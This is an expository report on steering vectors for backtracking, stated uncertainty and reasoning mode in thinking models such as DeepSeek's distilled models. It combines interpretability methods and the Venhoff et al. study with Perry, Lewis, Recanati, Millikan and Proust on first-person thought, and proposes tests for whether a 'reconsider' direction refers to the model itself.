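# Activation directions for backtracking, uncertainty and reasoning mode in thinking models

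## Reasoning models, internal directions and how steering works

A thinking model, also called a reasoning model, is a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. The trace often contains expressions of doubt, trial cases and changes of course, many of them opening with "Wait" or "But". Since 2025, several research groups have found numerical patterns inside these models that accompany such passages. By strengthening or weakening the patterns while the model runs, researchers can alter how often it changes course, how much doubt appears in the trace, or how long the reasoning is. Whether there is evidence for describing such a pattern as the model's sense that it may be wrong depends on how researchers find the patterns and what their experiments can show.

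### Two routes to a thinking model

Both routes start from a base model, a network trained on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The company DeepSeek used both and described them in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

One way to train a reasoning model is reinforcement learning. The model writes sixteen attempts at a problem with a known solution. A program checks each final answer, or runs the code for coding tasks, and assigns a reward. It also rewards attempts that place the reasoning between the required tags. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If four of the sixteen attempts are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6 (ignoring the formatting reward), and training makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely. The reward does not depend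 on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using only this method. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces also grew longer, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reflections.

DeepSeek presents this as reasoning that emerged on its own, but the same paper reports that the base model's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. The model had therefore probably already been trained on some reasoning traces, and reinforcement learning amplifies what a model already writes occasionally. As a check, DeepSeek repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before the first commercial reasoning model, and its AIME score also rose above the ordinary version's (22.3% against 7.9%). DeepSeek first trained the released model,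 R1, on thousands of examples in a conversational, human-like style, so some of the chatty tone of R1's traces was its developers' choice.

The other route is distillation. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen and Llama models to predict, token by token, 800,000 samples generated with R1. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model scored 72.6% on the same competition, compared with 47.0% for a model of that size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning.

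How a model was trained affects how to interpret a "Wait" in its output. Reinforcement learning makes the word more frequent if attempts that contain it tend to end well. A student model writes it because its teacher wrote it in similar places, whether or not the student's own computation had gone wrong. But imitation could also teach the student to detect mistakes, since detecting them makes it easier to predict where the teacher will change course.

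Here is a short invented trace, on whether n² + n + 11 is prime for every positive whole number n:

> The value is always odd, so the claim seems to hold. Hmm, I'm not sure that being odd is enough. Let me try n = 1. That gives 13, which is prime. And n = 10 gives 121, which is 11 × 11. Wait, then I shouldn't be trying to prove this. I'll give n = 10 as a counterexample.

The second sentence is stated uncertainty. The two trial values are example testing, in which the model makes up cases to check a working hypothesis. The sentence with "Wait" is backtracking, in which the model drops or rechecks its current line of reasoning. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used categories like these to label the traces of DeepSeek's distilled models.

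### Tokens, layers and activations

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Most researchers now use the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), in which each layer takes its input from a running sum, called the residual stream, and adds its result back to that sum. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A higher score makes that token more likely to come next.

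In this report, an activation is the residual stream vector at one layer for one token. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it has 4,096 entries. No single entry is special, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices to match without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions along which activations vary with some property of the text or the model's behaviour.

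The additive design also explains why researchers can steer a model so easily. Whatever one layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a vector that a researcher adds at layer 12 becomes part of the input to the layers that follow.

### Computing a direction and steering with it

The simplest way to get a direction is the difference of means. Take a set D₊ of examples with the property and a comparison set D₋, average the activations in each, and subtract:

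u = mean(D₊) − mean(D₋)

Ideally, each example in D₊ would have a counterpart in D₋ that differs only in the property. Such pairs are rare in reasoning traces, so Venhoff and colleagues use the full dataset as D₋.

Suppose activations had only two entries. If the average over backtracking sentences is (3, 1) and the average over all sentences is (1, 1), the direction is (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). Including the backtracking sentences in the second average does little harm, because it shortens the direction without changing where it points. If they make up a share p of the data, the subtraction gives (1 − p) times the difference between the backtracking and non-backtracking averages.

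The second entry cancelled because its average is the same for backtracking sentences and the rest. Any average difference between the two groups remains in the direction. If backtracking sentences tend to start with "Wait", come late in the trace or belong to harder problems, the direction (2, 0) mixes those features with backtracking itself, and the calculation can't separate them.

To steer, the researcher replaces an activation h with h + αv while the model is writing, where v is the direction and α is the steering strength. If h = (0.5, 2), v = (2, 0) and α = 1, the result is (2.5, 2). The first entry was below the overall average and is now close to the backtracking average of 3. With α = −1, the result is (−1.5, 2), which should make backtracking rarer. With α = 5, it is (10.5, 2), far beyond anything in the data that produced the direction, and we may learn little from the later layers'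 response about how they treat values between 1 and 3.

Steering also has an indirect effect through the text the model writes. Each token becomes part of the input for later tokens, so one extra "Wait" changes which continuations are likely even if the researcher stops steering right after it.

### Reading a direction

Steering changes a model's activations, but a researcher can also use a direction to measure activations without changing them. The simplest measurement is a projection, which is the dot product of an activation with the direction scaled to length one. For example, the direction (2, 0) scales to (1, 0), so the activation (0.5, 2) has a projection of 0.5. Steering with α = 1 adds (2, 0) to the activation, which raises the projection to 2.5.

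A probe is a small function trained to predict a property from activations. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes the usual procedure, which is to fit the probe on one dataset and score it on another. Most probes are linear classifiers or shallow networks. A good score means that the activation carries information about the property in the way that smoke carries information about fire, an example from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). But a model may carry information that none of its later layers use. Philosophers who write on representation have therefore set stricter criteria. One of Harding's (2023), discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), is that the system must use the information to perform the task.

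The logit lens shows which tokens a vector would favour if no layers remained. It multiplies an activation or direction from a middle layer by the unembedding matrix and ranks the tokens by score. This is reasonable because each layer adds to the residual stream, so part of what is in the stream at layer 12 may reach the end unchanged. If "Wait" and "But" top the list, the direction probably promotes those words directly. An uninformative list doesn't rule out an effect on these words, because later layers could still convert the direction into a "Wait".

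A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separately trained network that rewrites activations in terms of a learned dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of numbers f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, most of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the dictionary's directions in those amounts:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … (plus a constant)

Each dictionary entry is a feature with a fixed direction dᵢ and an activation fᵢ that varies from token to token. Training tries to keep both the reconstruction error and the sum of the feature activations low. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and x is (1.2, 1.6). The first two directions reconstruct x exactly with activations of 1.2 and 1.6, which sum to 2.8. The third reconstructs x exactly on its own with an activation of 2, so training favors it. Researchers hope that directions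 that lower the sum in this way across millions of tokens are also ones the model itself uses.

Unlike the difference of means, SAE training needs no labels. Researchers usually still need labels afterward to pick the few features related to reasoning out of thousands. A common method is to choose the features that are much more active on reasoning text than on other text.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that, in Google's Gemma 2 models, features whose favoured tokens matched their effect on the output steered much better than features whose activity matched the input text. The latter were relatively poor at steering even when they looked relevant to the concept in question. A label based on where a feature is active is therefore a rather weak guide to what the feature will do when amplified.

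### From effect to content

Suppose a researcher adds the direction (2, 0) to the model's activations and the model backtracks twice as often. This is causal evidence that the direction can change the behaviour, which no probe could provide.

It leaves open what the direction represents. The direction may represent an error in the reasoning, or it may only promote the word "Wait", after which the model continues the way reasoning traces containing that word usually do. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, raise the second possibility for SAE features: strengthening a feature that detects "wait" can change the style of the text that follows even though the feature represents neither reflection nor backtracking. The number of backtracking sentences would be the same in both cases.

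Adding αv to an activation changes the logits by approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of the logits' sensitivities to the activation. If Jw = 0 for some other vector w, then v and v + w have the same effect under this approximation. In the two-dimensional example, if the later layers respond only to the first entry, (2, 0) and (2, 5) steer identically, so we cannot tell from the output which of them is "the" backtracking direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) concludes from this that behaviour alone cannot establish what a steering vector represents.

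Their experiments support their claim less well than their algebra does. They added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for traits such as formality and politeness, and the trait scores hardly changed. But one would expect the steering to persist, because the sum still contains the original vector. When they compared raw logits, using perpendicular vectors of the same length as the steering vector, the additions often had a large effect. For formality in a Qwen model, the addition shifted the logits by 40.9, compared with 43.7 for steering itself, so such directions do affect the later layers. It seems safer to conclude that trait scores are coarse and that quite different interventions can produce the same score.

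A successful intervention also does not show how much the model normally uses the direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this problem can arise in activation patching, which takes the value of an activation along some direction from a run on prompt A and puts it into a run on prompt B. In a simple example, the activations are (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B. The first entry distinguishes the prompts, but later layers ignore it. They respond only to the second entry, which is dormant because it is zero on both prompts. The two activations differ by √2 along the direction (1, 1) scaled to length one, so patching along it adds (1, 1) to B's activation and gives (0, 1). The second entry is now nonzero, and the output changes as if the model had read A, through a pathway that neither prompt normally uses.

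Researchers disagree about how often this happens in real models. Makelov and colleagues themselves think that patches in the residual stream are less prone to it, and Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?* that other researchers reject the "dormant pathway" interpretation of one of the cases. The difference of means also avoids this problem. For the same two prompts it gives (2, 0), which has no dormant part, and adding it to B would change nothing. The risk is greatest for directions optimised to have an effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that such directions often change the output more than swapping in the entire activation does. This happens when the rest of the activation pushes the output the other way. For example, if the whole swap moves the output by 4 and one part moves it by 6, the rest contributes −2, and the 6 does not measure what the model does without intervention.

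Steering with a difference of means has its own form of the problem, since the researcher chooses the strength α and usually adds the vector at many tokens where the model would not have produced it. Subtracting the direction helps somewhat, because if backtracking falls when the researcher removes only as much of the direction as is normally present, the model was probably relying on it. But backtracking would also fall if the direction only produced the word "Wait" and the model needed that word to start backtracking.

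All of this applies to any steering vector, including one for politeness. Directions for backtracking and uncertainty are especially easy to over-interpret because they produce text in the first person. The invented trace contains "I'm not sure" and "I shouldn't be trying to prove this", but a model can produce the same phrases when writing a detective's monologue. A direction might make such sentences more frequent by favouring certain words, by changing how the model works through the problem, by tracking how well the reasoning is going, or by representing the reasoning as the model's own. It is therefore an open question whether a "reconsider" direction represents who is reconsidering.

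## What would make a direction refer to the model itself

### Four readings of a "reconsider" direction

A direction that changes how often a thinking model backtracks could do so in at least four ways.

The direction may be a word cue, which encodes only words that accompany reasoning, such as "Wait". If so, steering with it should produce little rechecking when the researcher stops the model from writing "Wait", "But" and "Hmm" by setting their logits very low. The direction should also be active where the same words are likely for other reasons, such as in casual dialogue.

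A behavioural mode is a way of proceeding, like writing formally. A model in a rechecking mode should still recheck when "Wait" is banned, because it can write "Let me redo that" or repeat the calculation. But the mode need not be stronger after a bad step than after a good one.

A signal about the reasoning tracks a property of the current reasoning, such as how unreliable a step is, without representing whose reasoning it is. If a researcher changes a 7 to an 8 in the middle of a correct calculation, the signal should rise before the model has written any doubt. It may rise just as much when the model reads the same error in a student's homework.

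Self-attribution means that the model represents itself as the one doubting or reconsidering. If the model does this, it should represent its own mistake differently from a student's, even when the mistake and the wording are identical.

More than one reading can be true of the same direction. A model that attributes doubt to itself would probably also write "Wait" more often, so finding "Wait" at the top of a logit-lens list doesn't rule out self-attribution. But it is less obvious what would count as evidence for self-attribution than for the other readings. Since the 1960s, philosophers have worked on the corresponding question of what makes a person's thought refer to the person thinking it.

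### First-person thought

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with a torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each lap, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

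No other description of him explains why he stopped. In a variant of the story, he sees his reflection in mirrors without recognizing himself and thinks, "He is making a mess." That belief is true of John Perry, but it would make him speed up to catch the man he sees. Even "John Perry is making a mess" would make him stop only if he also believed "I am John Perry," which is another first-person belief.

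Perry's solution is to separate what someone believes from the state they are in when they believe it. Anyone can believe of Perry that he is making a mess. Any shopper can also be in the state that goes with the sentence "I am making a mess", and each shopper in that state will check their own cart. The state explains why they all do this, although each believes something different.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, makes a similar point with possible worlds. He treats a proposition as a set of worlds, so that believing it means placing one's own world in the set. He then imagines two gods who know exactly which world they live in, and so know every true proposition. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. Because they live in the same world,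 no proposition distinguishes them. A property can, because Lewis treats it as a set of possible individuals, which may contain one god without the other. Neither god can ascribe the right property to himself. Lewis concludes that all belief is self-ascription of properties. For example, to believe that a glue dissolves in acetone is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where it does.

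Some philosophers deny that first-person thought is special in this way. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* discusses Perry's reply to two of them, Cappelen and Dever. They object that Lewis's properties explain little, because the explanation relies on an unexplained notion of self-ascription. *Primitive Self-Ascription* (2015) defends Lewis by arguing that he meant self-ascription to be a basic relation, not a case of ascribing a property to a self as one would to another person. If that is right, a first-person belief needs no component that stands for the believer.

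A language model can be in something like the mirror case. Suppose it grades a solution that it wrote in an earlier session, now labelled "student's answer". It may represent that the solution's author made an error and carry on grading, even though it is that author. The sentence "I made an error" is not a reliable sign of the first-person state either, because a language model writes "I" for whichever speaker's words it is generating. Perry accepts readiness to say such a sentence as one criterion for being in the state, but only for articulate and sincere adults.

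### Concerning oneself without representing oneself

When someone looks out of the window and thinks "it's raining", whether the thought is true depends on the weather in a particular place, but the thought may have no component that stands for that place. In "Thought without Representation" (1986), Perry says that a thought can concern something without being about it. The place is still part of the thought's truth conditions, as Esnaola stresses, and a thought can both concern a thing and be about it.

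The philosopher François Recanati extends this idea to the thinker in *Immunity to Error Through Misidentification* (2012), where he compares two ways of learning that one's legs are crossed. A person who sees crossed legs in a mirror has to identify them as their own and may get this wrong. If they instead feel the position of their legs from the inside, they cannot sensibly ask, "Someone's legs are crossed, but are they mine?" The content of the feeling is only a bodily position. The feeling concerns the person who has it because of its mode, the sense of one's own body, which carries no information about anyone else's limbs.

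An experience can be written as M(p), where M is its mode and p is its content. When someone feels their own legs, M determines whom the experience is about, but when they see themselves in a mirror, they are part of p. Recanati calls thoughts of the first kind implicitly *de se* (Latin for "about oneself") and thoughts whose content includes the thinker explicitly *de se*.

Recanati (2009), in *De re and de se*, describes the explicit kind using the metaphor of a mental file. Each person has a "self" file, which stores what they learn about themselves in ways no one else can, such as by feeling where their limbs are. The file can also hold information about them from other sources. Someone who feels that their legs are crossed can therefore combine "my legs are crossed" with a doctor's information, "I have a bad knee", and uncross their legs.

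A signal can refer implicitly to the system that receives it only if it can't carry information about anything else. The nerves in a person's legs meet this condition because they respond only to that person's legs, but a language model has no obvious equivalent. The same layers process the model's own reasoning trace, the user's question and any solution the user pastes in. A direction that responds to errors may therefore respond to other people's errors as well as the model's, much as sight shows a person other people's legs as well as their own.

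Some quantities inside the model, such as the spread of its next-token probabilities, are always facts about that model, even when the next word belongs to a character in a story. A direction that tracked this spread would concern the model in Recanati's sense, but one that tracked whether the current speaker sounds doubtful would not.

### Information, use and error

To represent the model, a direction must first qualify as a representation. Under Harding's (2023) criteria for representation in language models, an activation must carry information about a property, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the activation to misrepresent the property.

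Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, also treats the possibility of error as central to any theory of representation. She explains this possibility through function, which is roughly what a type of thing has done that explains why it keeps being reproduced. The eyeblink reflex survives because it sometimes keeps foreign matter out of the eye, although many blinks achieve nothing. Similarly, a direction that is active at many sound reasoning steps could still represent error if training kept it because it sometimes caught real mistakes.

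Millikan's theory concerns evolved and learned mechanisms, so applying it to a network requires a substitute for reproduction. Training is the natural candidate. Reinforcement learning keeps backtracking mainly because it corrects attempts that have gone wrong, whereas distillation keeps it because it matches the teacher. The theory might therefore assign different contents to directions in two models, even if those directions had the same effect on output.

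Millikan's main proposal is that some representations describe and direct at once. A hen's food call means both that there is food here and that her chicks should come and eat. The call leads the chicks straight to the action, without their first forming a belief about food, recalling a desire to eat and inferring what to do. A backtracking direction could work the same way, with "this line has gone wrong" and "go back" as two aspects of one state. Steering experiments would mostly reveal the directive aspect, and probes the descriptive one. Reading the direction as a behavioural mode would then be compatible with reading it as a signal about the reasoning.

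Content about the model itself would not be unusual. Ward (2026) observes that philosophers have focused on states that represent the environment, such as fly detectors and edge detectors, even though neuroscientists regularly ascribe content to error signals and internal tracking states.

None of this makes the direction represent whose reconsidering it is. Millikan discusses cells in monkeys' premotor cortex that fire when a monkey is about to pick up a small piece of food with its fingers, or sees another monkey do so. These cells could help guide the monkey's own hand without distinguishing its own grasp from the other monkey's. Likewise, a direction that is active for everyone's reconsidering could guide the model's own without distinguishing it from anyone else's.

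### Whether monitoring needs a concept of oneself

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. In a standard animal experiment, the animal can either answer a question or opt out. Suppose it opts out mainly on questions it would have got wrong. Langland-Hassan explains in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?* that whether this counts as metacognition depends on what one requires. The psychologist Josef Perner and the philosopher Peter Carruthers require the animal to use concepts of mental states in thoughts about its own mind, which it may not do. The philosopher Joëlle Proust does not require this.

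Carruthers's position draws on his general theory of self-knowledge. The National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011) presents his view that people know their own thoughts by interpretation, just as they know other people's. The evidence includes experiments in which small changes in context alter what people report about their current attitudes. In a discussion under Philosophy of Brains' *How does metacognition work?*, Proust summarizes the theory as the claim that, apart from having access to our own sensations and emotions, we attribute mental states to ourselves with the same capacities we use for others.

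In one respect, the theory suits a thinking model better than a person, because the model's input includes the trace it has generated so far. When the model outputs "I'm not sure about that step", it may have interpreted its own text the same way it would interpret a user's.

Proust argues that evaluating one's thinking does not require identifying an attitude, attributing it to oneself and then judging it as one would judge another person's. In an interview with the magazine 3:AM, she points to feelings of familiarity, which most vertebrates have and human infants have very early in life. These feelings do not require the infant to represent its own beliefs.

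Proust, in *Metacognition and metarepresentation*, lists further differences between monitoring one's thinking and having thoughts about thoughts. Monitoring has a direct causal link to the process it evaluates, which thoughts about thoughts lack. For example, one can judge that a colleague doubts a proof without going through the proof oneself. Unlike monitoring, thoughts about thoughts can nest without limit ("she thinks that I think that she knows") and be used in any inference.

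According to a review of Proust's book *The Philosophy of Metacognition*, she uses a deliberately neutral definition of metacognition, in which one part of a cognitive system evaluates or represents another part while it operates. A signal could meet this definition if it evaluated the ongoing reasoning and influenced the next step. Carruthers's standard, by contrast, requires self-attribution.

Thomas Metzinger's account adds control. In *The Myth of Cognitive Agency* (2013), he describes an "epistemic agent model", a system's conscious model of itself as something that actively acquires knowledge and controls its own thinking. He argues that this model disappears during mind-wandering, while thought continues, and returns when the person notices and takes back control. Even leaving consciousness aside, this is the most demanding of the three standards. The language model would have to represent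 itself, its reasoning and its control over that reasoning, whereas an error signal represents at most how the reasoning is going. Mind-wandering also suggests that changing course is weak evidence of such a self-model, because daydreamers constantly switch from one line of thought to another.

Research on language models has not settled on any of these standards. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) finds no clear definition of metacognition and notes that researchers often use the word when a model simply reflects on its output and revises it. That usage is compatible with all four readings.

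### Is a monitoring signal already a self-representation?

A car's fuel gauge has no symbol for the car and needs none, because it connects to only one tank. Such a symbol would always be the same, so it would carry no information and nothing in the car could use it. One can argue that a monitoring signal with only one possible owner doesn't need to represent that owner either. On this view, a high signal switches the model into a rechecking mode, and this fully explains the behaviour without adding a self. The rechecking applies to the right reasoning because the signal has no access to any other. Recanati's example supports this view, since a person can feel that their legs are crossed, and uncross them, without representing whose legs they are.

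The opposing argument is that the signal represents something about the system itself, because it responds to the system's progress, guides the correction of its reasoning, and can be wrong about both. This assumes that information, use and the possibility of error are enough to make a state a representation. The signal also has the same practical role as the first-person belief in Perry's supermarket example, which made him fix his own cart.

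A symbol for itself would not be enough to connect a model's states to its own actions. If a model had the internal label "system 7" for itself, the thought "system 7 made an error" would lead it to correct its own work only if it already treated system 7 as itself. Similarly, "John Perry is making a mess" stopped Perry only if he knew that he was John Perry. With or without such a label, there must be some unlabelled link between the state and the system's own actions, and it is reasonable to regard that link as the most basic form of self-representation. Recanati classes such states as *de se*.

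Critics can reply that by this standard, a thermostat that corrects for drift in its own sensor represents itself. A defender can accept this and say that self-representation comes in degrees. The two sides then disagree largely about what degree is enough for the term to apply.

The question of ownership depends less on how we define terms. Both arguments assume that the signal has only one possible owner, and for a language model that is an empirical matter. If the signal rises equally for the model's own mistake and for a mistake in a pasted essay, the signal alone can't distinguish them. The model would then need a marker of ownership to determine whether to correct its own reasoning or comment on someone else's. That marker could lie outside the "reconsider" direction, in whatever the model uses to track who is speaking.

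The usual way of computing directions would miss a component that stood for the model itself. Researchers compare backtracking sentences with other sentences from the same model's traces. The component would be equally present in both groups, so it would cancel, like the second entry in (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). Its absence from the resulting direction is therefore not evidence that the model lacks it.

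### Four tests

The tests below are this report's own application of the philosophical literature to activation directions. No single test is decisive.

| Test | Word cue | Behavioural mode | Signal about the reasoning | Self-attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the direction separate the model's own reconsidering from a described person's? | Not if the words match | Only if the model rechecks in one case and not the other | Only if the reasoning differs in quality | Yes, even when words, rechecking and quality match |
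| Can it be wrong about the model's state? | No | No, only unhelpful | Yes, if it tracks how the model's own reasoning is going | Yes, including about whose reasoning it is |
| Do several tasks draw on it? | Wherever the words occur | Wherever the model rechecks | Possibly | Yes, including tasks without rechecking |
| Can the model report it apart from the text already written? | No | Not expected | Possibly | Yes, if the model can report such states at all |

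**The model's own reconsidering versus a character's.** Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 in its trace and writes, "398. Wait, I made an error." (The answer is 408.) Suppose it also writes a story in which a teacher makes the same mistake and says, "398. Wait, I made an error." A direction that responds only to the wording should be equally active in both texts.

Subtracting one set of activations from the other is not enough, because stories differ from traces in many ways. Suppose the averages are (3, 1) for traces with reconsidering, (1, 1) for traces without it, (3, 0) for stories with reconsidering and (1, 0) for stories without it. The direct comparison gives (3, 1) − (3, 0) = (0, 1). This looks like a marker of the model's own reconsidering, but it is present in traces where nobody reconsiders anything. A better method is to compute the effect of reconsidering in each kind of text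 and then compare the effects:

[(3, 1) − (1, 1)] − [(3, 0) − (1, 0)] = (2, 0) − (2, 0) = (0, 0)

In this example, the direction (2, 0) represents reconsidering by anyone. The model may still distinguish the two cases by combining this direction with the second entry, so the result applies only to the direction, not to the whole model. If stories with reconsidering averaged (1.5, 0) instead, the result would be (2, 0) − (0.5, 0) = (1.5, 0), and the direction would respond more strongly to the model's own reconsidering.

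Even that would not establish self-attribution, because the direction could instead represent a behavioural mode. In the trace the model is about to redo the multiplication, while in the story Mara may put down the chalk and go home. The story should therefore have Mara redo the calculation on the page. A further variant drops the pronoun, so that the trace reads "The last step is wrong." A direction that represents self-attribution should still activate on this sentence, but one that tracks the word "I" should not.

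The closest analogue of the supermarket example would use a solution that the model actually wrote. The researcher would first present it as a student's, then tell the model that it wrote the solution itself, without changing the solution. A direction for self-attribution should become active at an error only after the model has been told.

Even with a positive result, the direction might refer only to the assistant as a character. A trace is text in a particular voice, which R1's developers partly chose, and a direction could separate that voice from Mara's without any connection to how the model's own computation is going.

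**Error about the model's state.** To test for such a connection, researchers need to measure the model's state independently of the direction. They could stop the model after a given step, let it finish the solution a hundred times and count the correct answers. A high projection on the direction is a false alarm if ninety answers are correct, and a low projection is a miss if only ten are. Across many steps, a useful signal should separate reasoning that will succeed from reasoning that will fail. Liu and colleagues similarly define metacognitive sensitivity by how well confidence separates correct from incorrect responses.

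A model's chance of solving a problem doesn't depend only on whether the text so far is correct. The model may easily recover from a wrong step, or go wrong after a correct one. Two models can also read the same half-finished proof when only one of them can complete it. A direction that represents errors in the text should behave similarly in both models, but one that represents the model's own chance of success should differ between them.

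Researchers can use steering to try to make a model misrepresent its own reasoning, by adding the direction after a sound step. If the model only checks the step and moves on, a change in reasoning mode is enough to explain the result. If it also lowers its estimate that it is correct and looks for a mistake that isn't there, the direction appears to represent the reasoning as wrong when it is sound. But the text the model writes after steering could also produce these effects, since having just written "that's wrong" could lead it to search for a mistake.

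**Use across tasks.** A self file is useful because it brings together information from many sources, which can then guide many kinds of action. A direction for the model's own unreliability should therefore affect more than mathematics. A researcher could compute the direction from mathematical traces, then test whether it changes how often the model declines to answer a factual question, uses a calculator or asks the user for clarification. The tasks need different outputs because "Wait" occurs in traces on almost every subject, so a direction that only cues that word could otherwise pass the test. Directions that track confidence and also control backtracking are natural candidates. A failure would count against a general self-representation but not against monitoring itself. Liu and colleagues note that people and language models may differ in whether their metacognitive skills are general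 or specific to a task.

The model's report of its own uncertainty should not depend only on the text. If a model writes "Hmm" and later says that it was unsure, it may only be inferring this from the "Hmm". To rule this out, a researcher can add the direction while the model reads a fixed, neutral passage, then stop steering and ask whether the model had doubts. The text is the same with and without steering, so any difference in the answers must come from the activations, which later tokens can still access through attention. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic includes a similar condition in his criteria for introspective awareness.

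The model's answer should not use words of doubt, since the stored activations may still favour words like "unsure". The researcher can ask for the letter A or B and randomize which one means "I had doubts". A correct report would show that the model has access to the state, but not that it represents the state as its own. A failed report shows less, because a state can exist without being reportable. Proust's infants, for example, have feelings of familiarity they cannot report.

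## Steering vectors taken from labelled reasoning behaviours

The most direct way to find a backtracking direction is to mark the sentences in which a model backtracks and average the activations over them. Venhoff and colleagues did this for backtracking, stated uncertainty and example testing in three of DeepSeek's distilled models. Later groups used similar directions to make reasoning shorter or longer and measured the effect on accuracy.

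### Labelling the traces

Venhoff and colleagues read 100 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and identified six behaviours. Three of them, restating the task, recalling facts and deducing the next step, occur in almost any worked solution. A fourth is example testing. The other two, backtracking and uncertainty estimation, are more typical of thinking models. They defined backtracking as abandoning the current approach for another, so rechecking a step and then keeping it doesn't count. Uncertainty estimation means explicitly stating confidence or doubt about the reasoning.

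Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 tasks for the study, in ten categories ranging from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. The distilled models answered them using at most 1,000 tokens per task, and GPT-4o split every trace into labelled passages.

The researchers also compared five distilled thinking models with five ordinary models of the same sizes on 100 of the tasks. The thinking models wrote 27.6 sentences per answer on average, and the ordinary models wrote 14.4. Backtracking made up 4% of the thinking models' sentences and 1% of the ordinary models'. At those rates, a thinking model backtracked about once per answer and an ordinary model about once in seven answers. Uncertainty made up 9% of sentences in the thinking models and 2% in the ordinary ones, while example testing made up 6% and 5%.

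Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that some of the labels are wrong. In one trace about drawing cards, the model calculates that 52 divided by 6 is about 8.666 and writes that it should perhaps compute the result step by step. GPT-4o labelled this as uncertainty, although the passage is about which method to use and expresses no doubt about the reasoning.

### From labels to vectors

For each labelled passage, the researchers collected activations at the passage's tokens and the token just before it, up to ten tokens in all. They included the preceding token because the model is about to start the behaviour there. They averaged these activations within each trace and then across traces, so a trace with one backtracking sentence counts as much as a trace with ten. They then subtracted the average over the full dataset to get the vector u.

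They then rescaled each vector to the length of the average activation ā at its layer:

u_scaled = u × ‖ā‖ / ‖u‖

Rescaling the vectors to the length of the average activation makes them equally long across behaviours, but their length no longer measures how much activations differ in real traces. If the original difference has length 2 and the average activation has length 20, adding the rescaled vector moves an activation ten times as far as the difference found in the data. Steering at that strength is weak evidence about the effects of the much smaller natural variation.

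### Choosing a layer by attribution patching

This procedure gives a candidate vector for every layer. One could test each candidate by adding it at its layer, running the model again and measuring how much the next-token prediction changes. That takes a separate run for every layer and passage, so Venhoff and colleagues used a cheaper approximation called attribution patching:

ΔL ≈ (a_patched − a)ᵀ · ∂L/∂a

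Here a is the original activation, L is a number that summarises the prediction, and ∂L/∂a lists how sensitive L is to each entry of a. One backward pass gives these sensitivities for all layers. The patched activation is a + u, so the estimated change in L reduces to uᵀ · ∂L/∂a. If u = (2, 0) and ∂L/∂a = (0.3, −1), the estimated change is 2 × 0.3 + 0 × (−1) = 0.6.

The approximation assumes that L changes at a constant rate along the whole of u, which is doubtful for a vector as long as the average activation. Venhoff and colleagues describe L as the KL divergence of the next-token prediction (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), but they don't specify what the patched prediction is compared with. It can't be the original prediction, because the divergence would then be at its minimum when nothing has changed, where its slope is zero, and the estimate would always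 be zero.

They averaged the absolute value of the estimate over all labelled passages and picked the layer with the highest average, excluding some early layers. The chosen layer for backtracking, uncertainty and example testing was layer 12 in Llama-8B and layer 29 in Qwen-14B. In Qwen-1.5B, it was layer 17 for backtracking, 18 for uncertainty and 15 for example testing.

A high score means that the direction affects the next word, but not necessarily that it makes backtracking more likely, because taking the absolute value discards the sign. The next word at the patched position is the first word of the labelled passage, which for backtracking is often "Wait". The method may therefore favour layers where the direction influences that particular word.

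The excluded early layers tracked particular words. In Llama-8B, the vectors from the first few layers closely resembled the embedding of some token, the vector the model starts from when it reads that token. This is unsurprising if many of the averaged passages contain "Wait". Qwen-14B did not show this pattern. Excluding these layers helps to avoid directions that only represent the word the model has just read, but a vector at layer 12 can still make the model write "Wait" by affecting later layers.

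### What steering did to each behaviour

Venhoff and colleagues added and subtracted the vectors on 50 new tasks. Adding a vector increased the share of the trace devoted to its behaviour, and subtracting it reduced that share. They show the effect sizes only in a bar chart, without exact figures, and don't report whether steering changed the accuracy of the answers. The steered traces in their appendix carry the same labels as the training data. If GPT-4o also assigned the labels in the main test, sentences that only sound like backtracking would count as successes.

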